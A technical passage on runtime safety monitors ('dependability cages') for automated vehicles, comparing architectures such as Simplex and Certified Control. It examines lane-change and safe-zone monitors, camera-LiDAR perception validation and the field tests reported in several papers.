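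In the third stage, engineers take the recordings back into development and find out whether the fault lies in the system, the requirements, the tests or the monitors. If the situation was new but the system handled it well, they can reproduce it in simulation and add it to the record so that it no longer causes an alarm. To reproduce it, they have to reconstruct some details. For instance, a recording may contain only the relative speed of two cars, while the simulator needs the speed of each. Engineers can also use the recordings to retrain a perception network.

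The cause of an alarm can be hard to find. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2026), a thesis on monitors for drones, proposes a method called trace repair. It looks for the smallest change that would make a recorded run satisfy its specification, which gives engineers an idea of what went wrong.

The record, like test kilometres, applies only to the version of the system that produced it, as Mauritz insists. After retraining a network, the developers have to rebuild the record, but they can do much of that by rerunning simulations. If the simulations are realistic, this is much better than starting again with billions of test kilometres.

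### How the cage differs from similar architectures

Engineers have combined complicated systems with simpler safeguards in several other ways. Aniculaesei and colleagues reviewed a number of them in 2023.

The best known is the Simplex architecture, introduced by Lui Sha. It has two controllers that can each do the whole job: a high-performance controller for normal use and a high-assurance controller that engineers understand well enough to trust. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the high-assurance controller when the system approaches an unsafe state. Simplex does not check whether the current situation has been tested, so an unfamiliar but clearly safe state causes no switch, whereas it would cause an alarm in a dependability cage. However, Simplex needs a known boundary around the safe states and a second controller that works everywhere inside it.

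Certified Control, by Daniel Jackson and colleagues, is a variation on Simplex in which the main controller must submit a certificate with each proposed action, containing evidence that the action is safe. A monitor checks the certificate before the action reaches the actuators, and blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one if the evidence is insufficient. They demonstrated this with a certificate for LiDAR data and proved by hand that the checking was correct. The approach has an advantage in cases like Williston, because a controller that had to prove the road was clear could not rely on an object list alone, since a missing entry is not evidence of a clear road.

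Aviation uses the term run-time assurance for a related arrangement. In a design by Costello and Xu for naval aircraft, one monitor receives the aircraft's current state and a projection of its future state. A second monitor determines whether the aircraft will violate its clearance envelope, the limits within which it may fly autonomously. If so, it switches the guidance to deterministic behaviour, which engineers can predict. The projection gives the system time to react before the violation, but the safeguard depends on a sound envelope and an accurate projection.

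The concept with the most similar name is the safety cage in SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians by Markus Borg and colleagues. It also looks for departures from the training data, using a learned anomaly detector on camera images in which SMIRK has detected a possible pedestrian. A set of rules then checks whether the detection is plausible, for example whether it is consistent with the laws of physics. SMIRK's cage guards against braking for something that isn't there, so a suspicious image is a reason not to brake, and the driver remains in charge. An alarm in a driverless van has the opposite effect, because without a driver the van cannot simply carry on.

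| Approach | What it trusts | What it checks | What it falls back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependability cage | The requirements, the record from development and the abstraction | The system's behaviour and whether the situation is familiar | Emergency braking, restricted driving, a remote operator or simpler perception |
| Simplex | The high-assurance controller and the switching rule | Whether the system is approaching an unsafe state | The high-assurance controller |
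| Certified Control | The monitor and its standard of evidence | The certificate for each proposed action | Blocking the action or choosing a safer one |
| Run-time assurance for naval aircraft | The clearance envelope and the projected flight | Whether the aircraft will violate the envelope | Deterministic guidance |
| SMIRK's safety cage | The anomaly detector and the plausibility rules | Whether a detected pedestrian is credible | No automatic braking, with the driver in charge |

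These approaches overlap. In the 2026 version by Aslam and colleagues, an unfamiliar object can cause the vehicle to switch from learned perception to a rule-based method, which groups LiDAR points and classifies the groups by size and shape. This resembles Simplex, in which a simpler component serves as the backup for a complex one. Tests of the vehicle with learned perception are not enough to establish how it will behave after the switch, so the rule-based method needs accepted tests of its own, ideally in the unfamiliar situations that would trigger it.

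## Telling internal deviations from external ones

An alarm helps engineers more if it also shows whether a deviation is internal or external. A deviation is internal if the system behaves differently from what its developers specified and tested, and external if the environment presents a situation they did not cover. If a van detects a pedestrian and drives on, its software needs changing. If it stops because it has met a flock of sheep for the first time, the developers may need only to add a test.

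The research overview from TU Clausthal divides the cage in the same way. A system dependability cage compares the system's observed behaviour with its tested behaviour, and an environment dependability cage does the same for the surroundings. The overview gives three reasons why critical scenarios arise in unknown environments. The internal reason is that a learning system's behaviour can conflict with its design specification. The external reason is that the description of the environment can be incomplete. The third reason is that developers leave things out of the specification, knowingly or not, which can lead to either kind of deviation.

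### One question for each monitor

The function monitor checks whether the system's behaviour is correct, and the situation monitor whether development covered the situation. Let s be the current abstract situation, a the action the system has chosen, and K the record of situations from accepted tests. The function monitor uses the requirements to compute A(s), the set of actions that are correct and safe in s. The two questions are then

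a ∈ A(s)? and s ∈ K?

The function monitor therefore compares the system's behaviour with the requirements, not directly with its behaviour in tests, so a manoeuvre that never occurred in a test still passes if the requirements allow it.

The older names come from this pair of questions. In his 2019 thesis, Mauritz calls the conditions for correct behaviour "qualitative" because a system either meets them or violates them, with no probabilities involved. He uses "quantitative" for the range of situations for which such a verdict holds, and admits that other authors use the word differently. Aslam and colleagues switched to "function monitor" and "situation monitor" in 2024, then renamed the second "anomaly monitor" in 2026. The monitor's task changed along with its name, since the 2026 version looks for things missing from the training data.

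### Four combinations on the motorway

Mauritz's lane-change assistant shows what the answers mean in combination. Its ODD is German motorways. One requirement is that before moving left, the assistant must consider vehicles approaching from behind in the left lane at a relative speed of at least 5 m/s (18 km/h). To make this checkable, Mauritz rewrites it as a prohibition on changing to the left lane if a vehicle behind in that lane has a relative speed of more than 5 m/s.

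The rule replaces the original requirement's "at least" with "more than", so a car closing at exactly 5 m/s falls under the requirement but not the rule. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) quotes the requirement with "at least" and then explains it with "exceeding". The difference is negligible on the road, but it shows how a monitor can enforce something other than what the engineers agreed. The rule also leaves out distance, which matters more. It forbids a lane change when a car 100 metres back is closing at 6 m/s and needs about 17 seconds to catch up, but allows one when a car 8 metres back is closing at 4 m/s and needs only two seconds. Some other requirement has to cover the second case.

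| | An accepted test covered the situation | No accepted test covered it |
|---|---|---|
| **The behaviour meets the requirements** | A car closes at 8 m/s in the left lane, and the assistant stays where it is. It may carry on. | The surrounding cars are in a new arrangement, none is closing fast, and the assistant moves left. Caution is advisable, and engineers should add a test. |
| **The behaviour violates a requirement** | A car closes at 8 m/s, and the assistant moves left. The cage should intervene, and engineers should look for a fault in the system. | Roadworks have shifted the lanes, a car closes at 9 m/s, and the assistant moves left. The cage should intervene, and engineers should examine both the system and the tests. |

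Mauritz judges the vehicle safe only when its behaviour meets the requirements in a tested situation. In the other three cases the monitors cannot guarantee safety, though the vehicle is not necessarily in danger. He treats a violated requirement as an immediate danger that calls for a safety measure. If the situation is merely unfamiliar, alerting the driver may be enough, but this is not possible in a driverless van.

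Correct behaviour in an untested situation is also the most common problem case. It accounted for over 95% of the distinct abstract situations in Mauritz's motorway recordings, so a vehicle that stopped for each one would make little progress.

A violation in a tested situation is rarer than one in an untested situation and gives engineers more information. The record contains only situations in which the function monitor accepted what the system did. If the same monitor raises an alarm in one of them, the system must have chosen a different action this time. The planner may have picked another of several equally good options, the two situations may differ in some detail that the abstraction drops, or the system may have changed since the test. Engineers can check each explanation by replaying the test.

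### What the function monitor's approval is worth

The two answers are not independent. In both Rausch and colleagues (2021) and Aslam and colleagues (2026), the function monitor judges behaviour on the assumption that the situation and the environment conform to the requirements specification. Mauritz explains that the monitor checks whether the action suits the input, but not whether the function was designed to handle that input.

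Suppose the lane-change assistant stays active after the vehicle leaves the motorway for a rural road. It catches up with a tractor, detects nobody approaching from behind on the left, and pulls out. This manoeuvre doesn't violate the 5 m/s rule. The rule makes sense on a motorway, where all traffic in the left lane travels in the same direction, but here the left lane is for oncoming traffic. Another requirement covers vehicles ahead in the neighbouring lane, but it was also meant for motorways. The assistant searches for gaps up to 100 metres ahead, and two cars approaching each other, each at 100 km/h, close that distance in under two seconds.

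The situation monitor can detect that the car is on a rural road only if the abstraction includes the type of road. The assistant is required to detect whether it is on a motorway. If it mistakes a rural road for a motorway, this internal deviation hides the external one, and both monitors may treat the road as a quiet motorway.

However, the function monitor's approval still has some value in many untested situations. Its assumption concerns the specification, which covers more situations than the record of tests that the situation monitor uses. A new arrangement of three cars on a German motorway is still within the specification, and the 5 m/s rule applies as intended. The rural road is outside the specification, but the situation monitor raises the same alarm for both, so a cage also needs a way to check whether the vehicle is still within its ODD.

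Sometimes the surroundings determine what counts as correct. The assistant is required to be able to change lanes in a traffic jam moving at less than 5 m/s, but also to prevent lane changes when its own speed is below 10 m/s. Mauritz's commentary limits the second requirement to normal traffic, although the requirement as written does not. Whether a lane change at 4 m/s is a violation therefore depends on whether the surroundings count as a jam. A monitor that applied the 10 m/s limit literally would raise an alarm at every lane change made under the jam requirement.

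This example also shows that the function monitor's alarms, like its approvals, become less reliable in unfamiliar surroundings. If a lane ends unexpectedly at roadworks, moving in front of a faster car may be safer than staying in the lane. Acting on such an alarm still makes sense, since a needless intervention usually does less harm than failing to prevent a collision. But the action needs to fit the traffic, because a sudden full stop on a motorway can itself cause a crash.

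There is little practical experience with the two monitors working together. Mauritz ran both on recordings of test drives because he had no prototype vehicle. The delivery van had only the function monitor. *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (2023) reports that the cage in a later delivery project, LogiSmile, also had only this monitor. Neither cage could flag when new surroundings made an approval unreliable. Aslam and colleagues built both monitors for their 2026 paper but evaluated them separately.

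### Drift, learning and other drivers' reactions

Both monitors can fail to detect a slowly drifting sensor. Suppose the lane-change assistant's sensor gradually begins to underreport closing speeds, until it reports 4.5 m/s for a car closing at 5.5 m/s. The assistant moves left. The rule permits this at the reported speed, and the tests covered cars approaching from behind that slowly. Neither monitor raises an alarm, although the vehicle has a fault and is behaving dangerously.

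Mauritz's monitors cover only the planning software, so the wrong speed comes from outside the monitored system, although the fault is internal to the vehicle. Engineers have to decide where the system ends before they can call a deviation internal or external. The assistant's requirements include a measure of incorrect sensor data and how long they last, but only for temporary errors. Drift is permanent, and it may never produce a sudden jump that a monitor could detect.

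When a component continues to learn after release, the resulting change in its behavior is an internal deviation, even if all the hardware works and the code contains no bug. The situation monitor may miss this deviation because the record of tested situations applies only to the version that the developers tested. It may find the current situation in that record and raise no alarm. The function monitor can still check the component's behavior, since the requirements remain valid whatever the component has learned. To avoid relying on outdated tests, the cage could store the system version with each tested situation and treat the situation as untested once the version changes.

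An internal deviation can cause an external one when other road users react to it. Suppose the assistant pulls out in front of a car that is 8 metres back and closing at 4 m/s, and the other driver brakes hard and swerves. If no other rule covers the short distance, the function monitor raises no alarm at the lane change. A moment later, the situation monitor raises one because no test included a swerving car. An engineer who looks only at the moment of the alarm will add a test with an erratic driver, even though the fault lay in the assistant's decision to pull out.

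Even the preceding situations, which the cage also stores, may not show which vehicle caused a change. They give only relative speeds, so a shrinking gap can mean that the car behind accelerated or the automated vehicle slowed down. Mauritz acknowledges that different combinations of actions can produce the same change between two abstract situations, and his method selects one combination when it builds a test. Storing the automated vehicle's own speed and steering commands as well would remove much of this ambiguity.

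Aniculaesei and colleagues (2025) cite research in which automated vehicles hesitated at junctions, which can lead human drivers to run into them from behind. Waiting too long at a junction may not violate any safety requirement, so the first sign of a problem may be the behaviour of the car behind.

### The camera check changes category

The delivery van's camera check, which rejects images whose sharpness falls below a threshold, shows how difficult the classification is in practice. In 2023, Aniculaesei and colleagues listed it as safety requirement SR2, which states that the driving system shall operate only if the camera's image data are valid. In 2025, they listed it as ODD constraint ODD-C1, which states that the system shall operate only under appropriate lighting conditions, as determined from the camera data. They explain that a safety requirement defines the desired behaviour of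 the driving system, while an ODD constraint concerns the environment in which it operates. In both versions, the check measures sharpness and runs in the function monitor.

The new label fits only some of the cases. According to the 2025 paper, darkness and leaves on the lens can both reduce sharpness, but only darkness is a lighting condition. A leaf is an obstruction and would blur the image just as much at noon. The field tests also used obstructions: a piece of cloth in front of the camera in the 2023 paper and a translucent bag over the lens in the 2025 paper. These are reasonable tests of SR2, but they provide little evidence about ODD-C1 as worded, because no reported test involved driving the van into the dusk to see when it would stop. Dusk is worth testing because automated vehicles had 5.25 times as many accidents as human drivers at dawn and dusk, according to an analysis by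 Abdel-Aty and Ding cited in the 2025 paper.

Both versions of the rule have the same form, which explains why both labels seem plausible. Let C be the condition that the camera image is good enough. The rule is

the system drives itself ⇒ C.

It is an external deviation when a leaf or nightfall makes condition C false, and an internal one if the system then continues to drive itself. The 2025 label emphasises the condition, while the 2023 label emphasises the system's duty to stop. Because the cage triggers the stop as soon as C is false, a recording of the event does not show whether the driving software would have noticed the problem.

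Many limits on the surroundings can be written either as requirements on behaviour or as restrictions on the ODD. For example, the lane-change assistant must not change lanes in tight bends, because the actuators might not keep the vehicle in its new lane. Mauritz's source lists this as a requirement on behaviour. An engineer could also have excluded tight bends from the ODD, but then the assistant would have to switch off at every such bend instead of staying in its lane.

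### What depends on the label

For the van, the label made no difference to the immediate reaction. In 2025, Aniculaesei and colleagues treated any violation of the safety requirement or the ODD constraint as a critical failure, and either one led to an emergency stop. They left the distinction between critical and non-critical failures to future work. A more discriminating cage would need to know the cause of the blurred image:

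| Cause | Type of deviation for the van as a whole | Sensible reaction | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf on the lens | External, with a working camera | Stop and send someone | Remove the leaf |
| Nightfall | External | Drive to a suitable stopping place while there is enough light | Wait for daylight, or develop and test the van for night driving |
| Lens knocked out of focus | Internal | Stop, or continue slowly if other sensors cover the area | Take the van to a workshop |
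| Software that corrupts images | Internal | Stop, or switch to a backup | Correct the software in every van |

Sharpness alone is not enough to tell these causes apart. A sharpness check can also miss a problem, because if someone knocks the camera so that it points at the rooftops, its images may still be sharp.

The label matters more for later repairs. Mauritz's procedure sends violations of requirements to the people who maintain the requirements, design and code, and untested situations to the people who write the tests. Neither group can do much about a single leaf on a lens. But if the company records a hundred stops caused by blocked lenses as departures from the ODD, it may blame them on the season. If it records them as failures to meet a requirement, someone is more likely to ask why the camera sits where leaves collect, or why it has no wiper.

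The label also affects which safety standard seems to apply. Aniculaesei and colleagues assign the leaf to ISO 21448 because the sensor works correctly but the environment has made it inadequate. A loose lens would fall under ISO 26262, which covers faults. The camera check produces the same alarm for both, so the company needs to diagnose the cause before it can use the alarm as evidence under either standard.

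Liability is less clear. Suppose the van hits someone at dusk because the check accepted a poor image. Under SR2, the manufacturer has said that the system will not drive with invalid images, so the accident looks like a defect. Under ODD-C1, the manufacturer could argue that the van was outside its design conditions and that the operator should not have sent it out so late. That argument is weak for a driverless van, because ODD-C1 makes the driving system responsible for operating only in suitable light, and nobody is on board to notice when it gets too dark.

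In the 2025 design, a remote operator takes responsibility for the van when it stops after an alarm, whatever the cause, and can pass that responsibility to someone nearby. For a leaf on the lens, that person is the postman, who removes the leaf and reports back.

### Separating faulty sensors from unusual surroundings

Fault diagnosis usually examines the sensor, while ODD monitoring examines the conditions around the vehicle. Aslam and colleagues (2026) discuss an example of fault diagnosis, a monitoring system for autonomous delivery vehicles by Ge, Sun and Li. The system concentrates on problems with individual sensors and cannot reconfigure the vehicle when something serious goes wrong. The van's camera check also examines one sensor's output, but uses it to assess the surroundings.

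Comparing several sensors would often distinguish internal deviations from external ones. The full-size test van had four cameras and eight LiDAR sensors. A leaf blurs only one camera. Nightfall darkens all four cameras but not the LiDAR, which supplies its own light. Dense fog is likely to affect both the cameras and the LiDAR. None of these patterns is conclusive, because mud can cover several lenses at once, but the remote operator would learn more from them than from the word "invalid" on a screen.

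Another possibility is to check the vehicle's perception against outside data. Aslam and colleagues describe a method by Castelino and colleagues (2024) that uses data from other vehicles and roadside sensors. If a roadside camera detects a pedestrian whom the van has missed, the fault most likely lies in the van's own perception. The 2025 paper mentions 71 masts along the A39 motorway in Lower Saxony that track road users and can communicate with suitably equipped vehicles. Outside data is available only where the equipment has been installed, so Aslam and colleagues regard it as an extra layer of safety that cannot replace on-board monitoring.

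Unusual surroundings can also trigger the function monitor directly. In a 2026 test by Aslam and colleagues, a box with a picture of a car on it stood in the road. The camera software classified it as a truck, while the LiDAR software did not recognise a vehicle. The function monitor detected the contradiction and triggered an emergency stop. Both sensors were working, and the box was an external deviation that showed up as an internal inconsistency. The monitor could not identify which perception model was wrong because, with only two, there was no majority.

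## Checking the system's own behaviour

The function monitor that stopped the car in front of the box compared the outputs of two perception models. Earlier versions checked a lane-change assistant's decisions or looked for obstacles in a delivery van's path. All of them compare the system's situation with its behaviour, and Mauritz's thesis gives the fullest description of how to do this.

### From raw data to an alarm

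Mauritz connected the monitor to the lane-change assistant at two points. The monitor received the same description of the surrounding traffic as the assistant, just before the assistant assessed it. It also received the target point for the car to drive towards, just after the assistant had made its decision.

The input abstraction reduces the traffic description x to an abstract situation s, and the output abstraction reduces the target point u to an abstract action a. The abstract behaviour function then computes A(s), the set of permitted actions, and the conformity oracle checks whether a is in it. If α and β stand for the two abstractions, the monitor raises an alarm whenever

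β(u) ∉ A(α(x)).

Suppose a car is 40 metres behind in the left lane and closing at 8 m/s. The input abstraction keeps the lane but reduces the speed to "above the 5 m/s limit". The assistant's target point is 30 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the left, which the output abstraction reduces to "change to the left lane". The abstract behaviour function applies the requirements and excludes this action, leaving perhaps "stay in lane" and "change to the right lane". The conformity oracle compares the assistant's action with this set and finds no match, so the monitor raises an alarm. On Mauritz's motorway recordings, the monitor ran about 20 such checks per second.

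The abstract behaviour function can be much simpler than a planner, because it only has to exclude bad actions, not find the best one. It also doesn't need the planner's source code. An industrial partner had given Mauritz only the compiled version of the assistant, and the monitor worked with that. However, the monitor could use only the data that the assistant made available, which turned out to be an important restriction.

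### Where the engineers and the monitor disagreed

The partner's engineers and the monitor both evaluated the 24 simulated test cases, which lasted just under 15 minutes in total. The engineers compared the car's behaviour with what they had expected. The monitor marked a test as failed if the assistant violated a requirement in even one abstract situation.

| | Monitor passed the test | Monitor failed the test |
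|---|---|---|
| **Engineers passed the test** | 14 | 8 |
| **Engineers failed the test** | 2 | 0 |

The two checks disagreed on 10 of the 24 tests, and no test failed both. Two tests failed only the engineers' check. In one, the assistant did not get through a convoy in the right lane to reach its exit. The developers later corrected this fault, but missing an exit breaks no safety rule. In the other, the software could not drive far enough off the centre of its lane to set up the test.

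The eight tests that only the monitor marked as failed had three causes. In three tests, the assistant made real errors while changing lanes, violating requirements in more than 100 situations in each test. The engineers had watched the same simulations and missed these errors. In another three, the assistant had not sent the monitor the locations of motorway exits, so the monitor could not properly apply the restrictions on lane changes near them. In the last two, the simulation contained lane markings of an unknown type, which the assistant treated as no marking and the monitor treated as a line that cars must not cross. It is debatable whether those two alarms were wrong, since crossing an unidentified line isn't obviously safe.

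An earlier version of the monitor had done much worse because it required the assistant to prevent lane changes if the car was more than 0.4 metres from the centre of its lane. A car has to move farther than that to change lanes, so the monitor classed every lane change as unsafe. Mauritz then exempted lane changes already under way. The mistake was easy to notice because it affected every lane change, but a rule that is wrong only for rare manoeuvres could stay in a monitor for much longer.

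False alarms in simulation also leave gaps in the record of tested situations. Mauritz ended up using only the monitor's verdict to decide which tests counted towards this record. It therefore contains 77 abstract situations from the 16 tests that the monitor passed, including the two that the engineers had failed. It contains nothing from the five tests with missing exit data or unknown markings, even though the engineers had accepted them. The situation monitor will later treat any situation that appeared only in those five tests as new.

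Mauritz next ran the monitor in simulated random traffic, in four runs of about ten and a half minutes. It classified the assistant's behaviour as unsafe in 0% to 2.17% of situations. On recordings of real drives, the share was 2.70% on the A2 motorway and 1.98% on the quieter A39. At 20 classifications per second, these shares amount to roughly nine and a half seconds out of six minutes on the A2 and eight seconds out of six and a half minutes on the A39.

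Those percentages are not error rates for the assistant because, given the simulation results, some alarms may not indicate real faults. This is a particular concern because the recordings used real sensor data, whereas the simulator supplied perfect object positions. The recorded traffic also couldn't react to the assistant's decisions. If the assistant chose to pull out in front of a faster car, the recorded car carried on as before. The trial therefore shows that the monitor can process real motorway data and flag the assistant's decisions, but not that acting on its alarms would have prevented any accidents.

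### The safe zone

In *Assuring the Safety of End-to-End Learning-Based Autonomous Driving through Runtime Monitoring*, Zhang, Grieser and colleagues (2020) studied a system that has no intermediate steps with readable output, such as a lane-change assistant's planner. A neural network on a model vehicle turned LiDAR data directly into motor torque and steering angle. They trained it on sensor data and control commands recorded while someone drove the vehicle remotely.

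The network could learn safety rules only implicitly. A person who steers around obstacles demonstrates a safe distance without stating it, and there is no guarantee that the network will learn it. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a monitor with explicit safety rules and a component that brings the vehicle to a safe state when it breaks a rule. Since the network produces no object list or planned manoeuvre, such a monitor has to judge the network's behaviour from the sensor data and the vehicle's movement.

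The group's safe zone dates from this project. It is the area a vehicle needs to stop, so nothing should be standing in it. The monitor recalculates the zone from the current speed and steering angle. The zone gets longer at higher speeds and changes from a rectangle to a segment of a circle when the vehicle turns.

The safe zone has two parts. The inner part, the clear zone, covers the vehicle's braking path. The focus zone extends the clear zone by a constant margin. According to Aslam and colleagues (2026), the focus zone applies when the vehicle drives with full autonomy, and the clear zone applies in restricted modes, for example at reduced speed.

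A simple estimate of their length takes the braking distance from speed v at deceleration a and adds the distance covered during the reaction time t:

d = v·t + v²/(2a).

For example, if t is 0.5 seconds, a is 5 m/s² and the margin is 1 metre, a vehicle moving at 5 m/s travels 2.5 metres before the brakes act and another 2.5 metres while braking. The clear zone is then 5 metres long and the focus zone 6 metres. If the monitor triggers an emergency stop as soon as an obstacle enters the focus zone, the vehicle stops 1 metre in front of it.

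| Speed | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Clear zone | Focus zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h (1.4 m/s) | 0.7 m | 0.2 m | 0.9 m | 1.9 m |
| 18 km/h (5 m/s) | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 5.0 m | 6.0 m |
| 20 km/h (5.6 m/s) | 2.8 m | 3.1 m | 5.9 m | 6.9 m |
| 72 km/h (20 m/s) | 10.0 m | 40.0 m | 50.0 m | 51.0 m |

The group's own calculation also accounts for the vehicle's dimensions and steering, but the basic relationship is the same. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed while the margin stays constant, so the margin offers less protection at higher speeds. If the reaction takes 0.7 seconds instead of 0.5, the vehicle travels an extra metre at 5 m/s, which uses up the whole margin, and an extra 4 metres at 20 m/s.

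The formula also assumes that the obstacle stays still. From 5 m/s, the vehicle takes 1.5 seconds to stop, and a child running at 3 m/s covers 4.5 metres in that time. A child who is well to the side of the zone when the monitor checks it can therefore be in front of the vehicle before it stops. The assumption is consistent with the van's safety requirement, which covers only collisions with static obstacles. In 2023, Aniculaesei and colleagues were planning a larger evaluation with moving obstacles.

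Conversely, the safe zone can cause false alarms. If the margin is 1 metre, a van due to stop 80 centimetres behind a parked car will have the car in its focus zone. The monitor doesn't account for the planned stop because it uses the current speed and steering angle rather than the planned route. The lane-change monitor, by contrast, evaluated a manoeuvre from its target point.

### Finding obstacles in the zone

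On the delivery van, a LiDAR detector checks whether the zone is empty. LiDAR produces a cloud of points, each marking a spot where something reflected its laser light. According to the 2025 paper by Aniculaesei and colleagues, the detector reports an obstacle when the number of points inside the zone exceeds a threshold.

The detector doesn't need to identify the obstacle. A sofa that has fallen off a lorry reflects laser light even if no perception network was trained on sofas in the road. The detector is therefore better suited to unfamiliar objects than a comparison of object lists, which only covers objects the networks have recognised.

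But some points don't come from obstacles. The road reflects laser light, and sensor noise creates "ghost points" where there is nothing. According to *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery*, Helsch and colleagues revised the safe-zone method in 2022 to deal with both problems. They used a height limit, called a z-cutoff, to separate relevant points from the background, and a clustering algorithm to find points close enough together to form an object.

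Both filters can also remove real obstacles. If the height limit were 30 centimetres, for example, the detector would ignore a pallet lying flat on the road. It could also mistake the road for an obstacle, because a 5% ramp starting at the front bumper rises 30 centimetres within 6 metres. The group acknowledged in 2023 that its height limit did not always separate the ground from everything else.

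### Driving the van at an obstacle

Aniculaesei and colleagues first tried this monitor on a model car in the laboratory, on a track of black mats with road markings. An obstacle in the safe zone triggered an emergency stop, as intended. They then moved to PLUTO, the full-size electric van, on a test track in Braunschweig. PLUTO handled very differently from the model car, its LiDAR sensors produced much more data, and being outdoors added more noise. The group measured how the van moved in several test drives and adjusted the safe zone to match.

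In the main test, PLUTO drove towards a static obstacle, but the group's two accounts give different speeds and results. According to the 2023 paper, the van drove at about 5 to 20 km/h, and the emergency stop halted it at least 1 metre before the obstacle. The 2025 paper by Aniculaesei and colleagues gives speeds of 5 to 20 m/s (18 to 72 km/h) and says that the system requested the emergency stop 1 metre before impact.

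The test described in the 2025 version could not have succeeded. To stop within 1 metre, a vehicle travelling at speed v must decelerate at v²/2, even if it reacts instantly. That is 12.5 m/s² from 5 m/s and 200 m/s² from 20 m/s. Tyres on dry asphalt allow roughly 8 to 10 m/s². At 20 m/s, PLUTO would have hit the obstacle almost without slowing down.

The 2023 version is plausible. With the illustrative values, a van at 20 km/h has to begin its emergency stop about 7 metres before the obstacle to end up 1 metre away, which is well within LiDAR range. The later paper most likely has "m/s" where it should have "km/h", and gives the final gap of 1 metre as the distance at which the stop began. The difference matters for applying the result elsewhere, because the safe zone would be about 7 metres long at 20 km/h but about 51 metres at 72 km/h (20 m/s). A 51-metre zone drawn from the current steering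 angle would often include trees and parked cars beside the next bend.

The group also used the test for calibration, adjusting the zone and the LiDAR detector until PLUTO stopped at the right distance at the test speeds. After they tuned the noise filter, the van completed several laps without unnecessary stops. This is a reasonable way to set up a prototype, but the tests used for tuning can't show how well the settings work on another road or with another load. The 2023 paper calls its evaluation qualitative and doesn't report the number of runs or a rate of missed obstacles.

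### Comparing two object lists

The LiDAR detector can protect a vehicle from an obstacle that the perception software has missed, but it can't check whether that software is working properly. In 2024, Aslam and colleagues built a function monitor to do this. Its perception validator compares the object lists from two AI systems, one using a camera and the other using LiDAR.

The validator first discards every object outside the safe zone. The two sensors have different ranges and fields of view, so their readings would constantly differ for distant objects. Most of those differences don't matter for the next few seconds of driving.

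For each remaining object, the validator looks for a counterpart in the other list. The two must have the same class, and their distances and sizes must agree within set thresholds. The validator waits before raising an alarm about an unmatched object, because the two systems may not produce their results at the same moment. If the object still has no match when its time limit expires, the validator sets its output, a single flag for the entire zone, to false.

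In an invented example, a van drives at 5 m/s with a focus zone of 6 metres. Distances may differ by up to 0.5 metres and widths by up to 0.3 metres.

| Camera list | LiDAR list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, 4.0 m away, 0.6 m wide | Pedestrian, 4.2 m away, 0.5 m wide | Match |
| Cyclist, 5.2 m away, 0.6 m wide | Pedestrian, 5.1 m away, 0.6 m wide | No match, because the classes differ |
| Lorry, 30 m away, 2.5 m wide | No entry | Ignored, because it is outside the zone |

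The second row makes the flag false once the time limit expires. But both systems have detected a person about 5 metres ahead, and the van should brake whether or not that person has a bicycle. The flag would also be false if the LiDAR system had missed the person, which is a much more serious error. A remote operator would need to see the two lists to tell these cases apart.

The time limit also has to be short. At 5 m/s, a van that waits 0.2 seconds for a match travels 1 metre, which uses up the whole margin in the safe-zone example. Engineers therefore need to include the waiting time in the reaction time when they calculate the zone. But a very short limit would cause alarms whenever one system was slightly slower than the other.

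Filtering by distance before matching can create false disagreements. If the camera system places a pedestrian 5.9 metres away and the LiDAR system places the same pedestrian 6.1 metres away, a 6-metre filter keeps only the camera's entry. When the van is moving towards the pedestrian, the disagreement ends after a fiftieth of a second, once the van has covered the remaining 10 centimetres. It can persist when the van is stationary, so a tolerance at the edge of the zone would be useful.

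Aslam and colleagues evaluated the validator in three scenarios with a stationary model car. These tests can show whether the software matches or rejects the right detections, but not whether the validator finishes in time for the vehicle to brake or copes with objects that enter the zone at speed. They also provide little evidence about the size of the safe zone, because the simple stopping formula gives a stationary vehicle a braking distance of zero.

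### The picture of a car

The 2026 trial used a real car, a Volkswagen ID.3 with a sensor box on its roof. The box contained three LiDAR sensors and four cameras, but Aslam and colleagues used only the front LiDAR, a front colour camera, a depth camera and a satellite positioning sensor. The positioning sensor supplied the speed and steering angle for the safe zone. Two open-source perception models, one for the camera and one for LiDAR, produced the object lists.

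The researchers placed the box with the car picture in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld. The LiDAR model registered the box only as a sparse group of points without a class, which conflicted with the camera model's label, "truck". This conflict had no effect until the ID.3 drove close enough for the box to enter the safe zone, which led to the emergency stop.

Stopping was correct, since there was a box in the road, but the trial doesn't show that comparing perception models made the difference. The LiDAR had registered points from the box, so the simpler detector on PLUTO might also have stopped the car, depending on its threshold. The difference between the two methods would be clearer if the picture were on a billboard beside the road, inside the zone but not in the car's way. Aslam and colleagues mention billboards as a possible cause of unnecessary manoeuvres. A monitor that stops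 the car at every disagreement would probably stop it for such a billboard, so a perception error would cause the kind of manoeuvre that the monitor was meant to prevent.

The function monitor's evaluation, which Aslam and colleagues describe as qualitative, consisted of this one scenario. They leave measurements on public roads to future work. A single successful stop is not enough to estimate how often the monitor would miss a dangerous error or stop the car for a harmless one.

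### Why two models are not enough, and three may not be either

The 2026 design requires a majority of independent perception models to confirm every object in the safe zone before the software combines their results. The thresholds for agreement come from a hazard analysis, in which engineers assess what could go wrong and how serious it would be. If one model deviates too far from the others, a component called the voter excludes it, and the vehicle continues with the rest.

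The ID.3 had only two models, so the voter had no basis for excluding either one. Stopping was the only cautious response. The trial therefore could not demonstrate the design's main benefit, which is that a vehicle can keep driving safely after one model fails.

A third model would allow the car to continue when two models disagree, but the majority could be wrong. Suppose two LiDAR models miss a pedestrian in dark clothing and a camera model detects her. The majority rule would leave her out of the combined object list. The voter may also exclude the camera model for deviating from the others, although only the camera model is right. With two models, the same disagreement would have stopped the car.

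The majority rule therefore protects better against false detections than against missed objects. For a vehicle in traffic, missing an object is usually worse. One could, for instance, let a single credible detection trigger braking but require a majority before the car ignores an object. This would cause more unnecessary stops, and the thresholds from the hazard analysis would have to reflect that choice.

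A more basic problem is that the monitor raises no alarm when all the models miss the same object, because the rule applies only to objects that at least one model has perceived. Using different sensors makes this less likely, because darkness affects a camera much more than it affects LiDAR. But heavy fog can impair both, and two networks trained on similar street scenes may both miss a person in an unusual posture. How much a second model helps depends on how often the two fail together, which is hard to measure when failures are rare.

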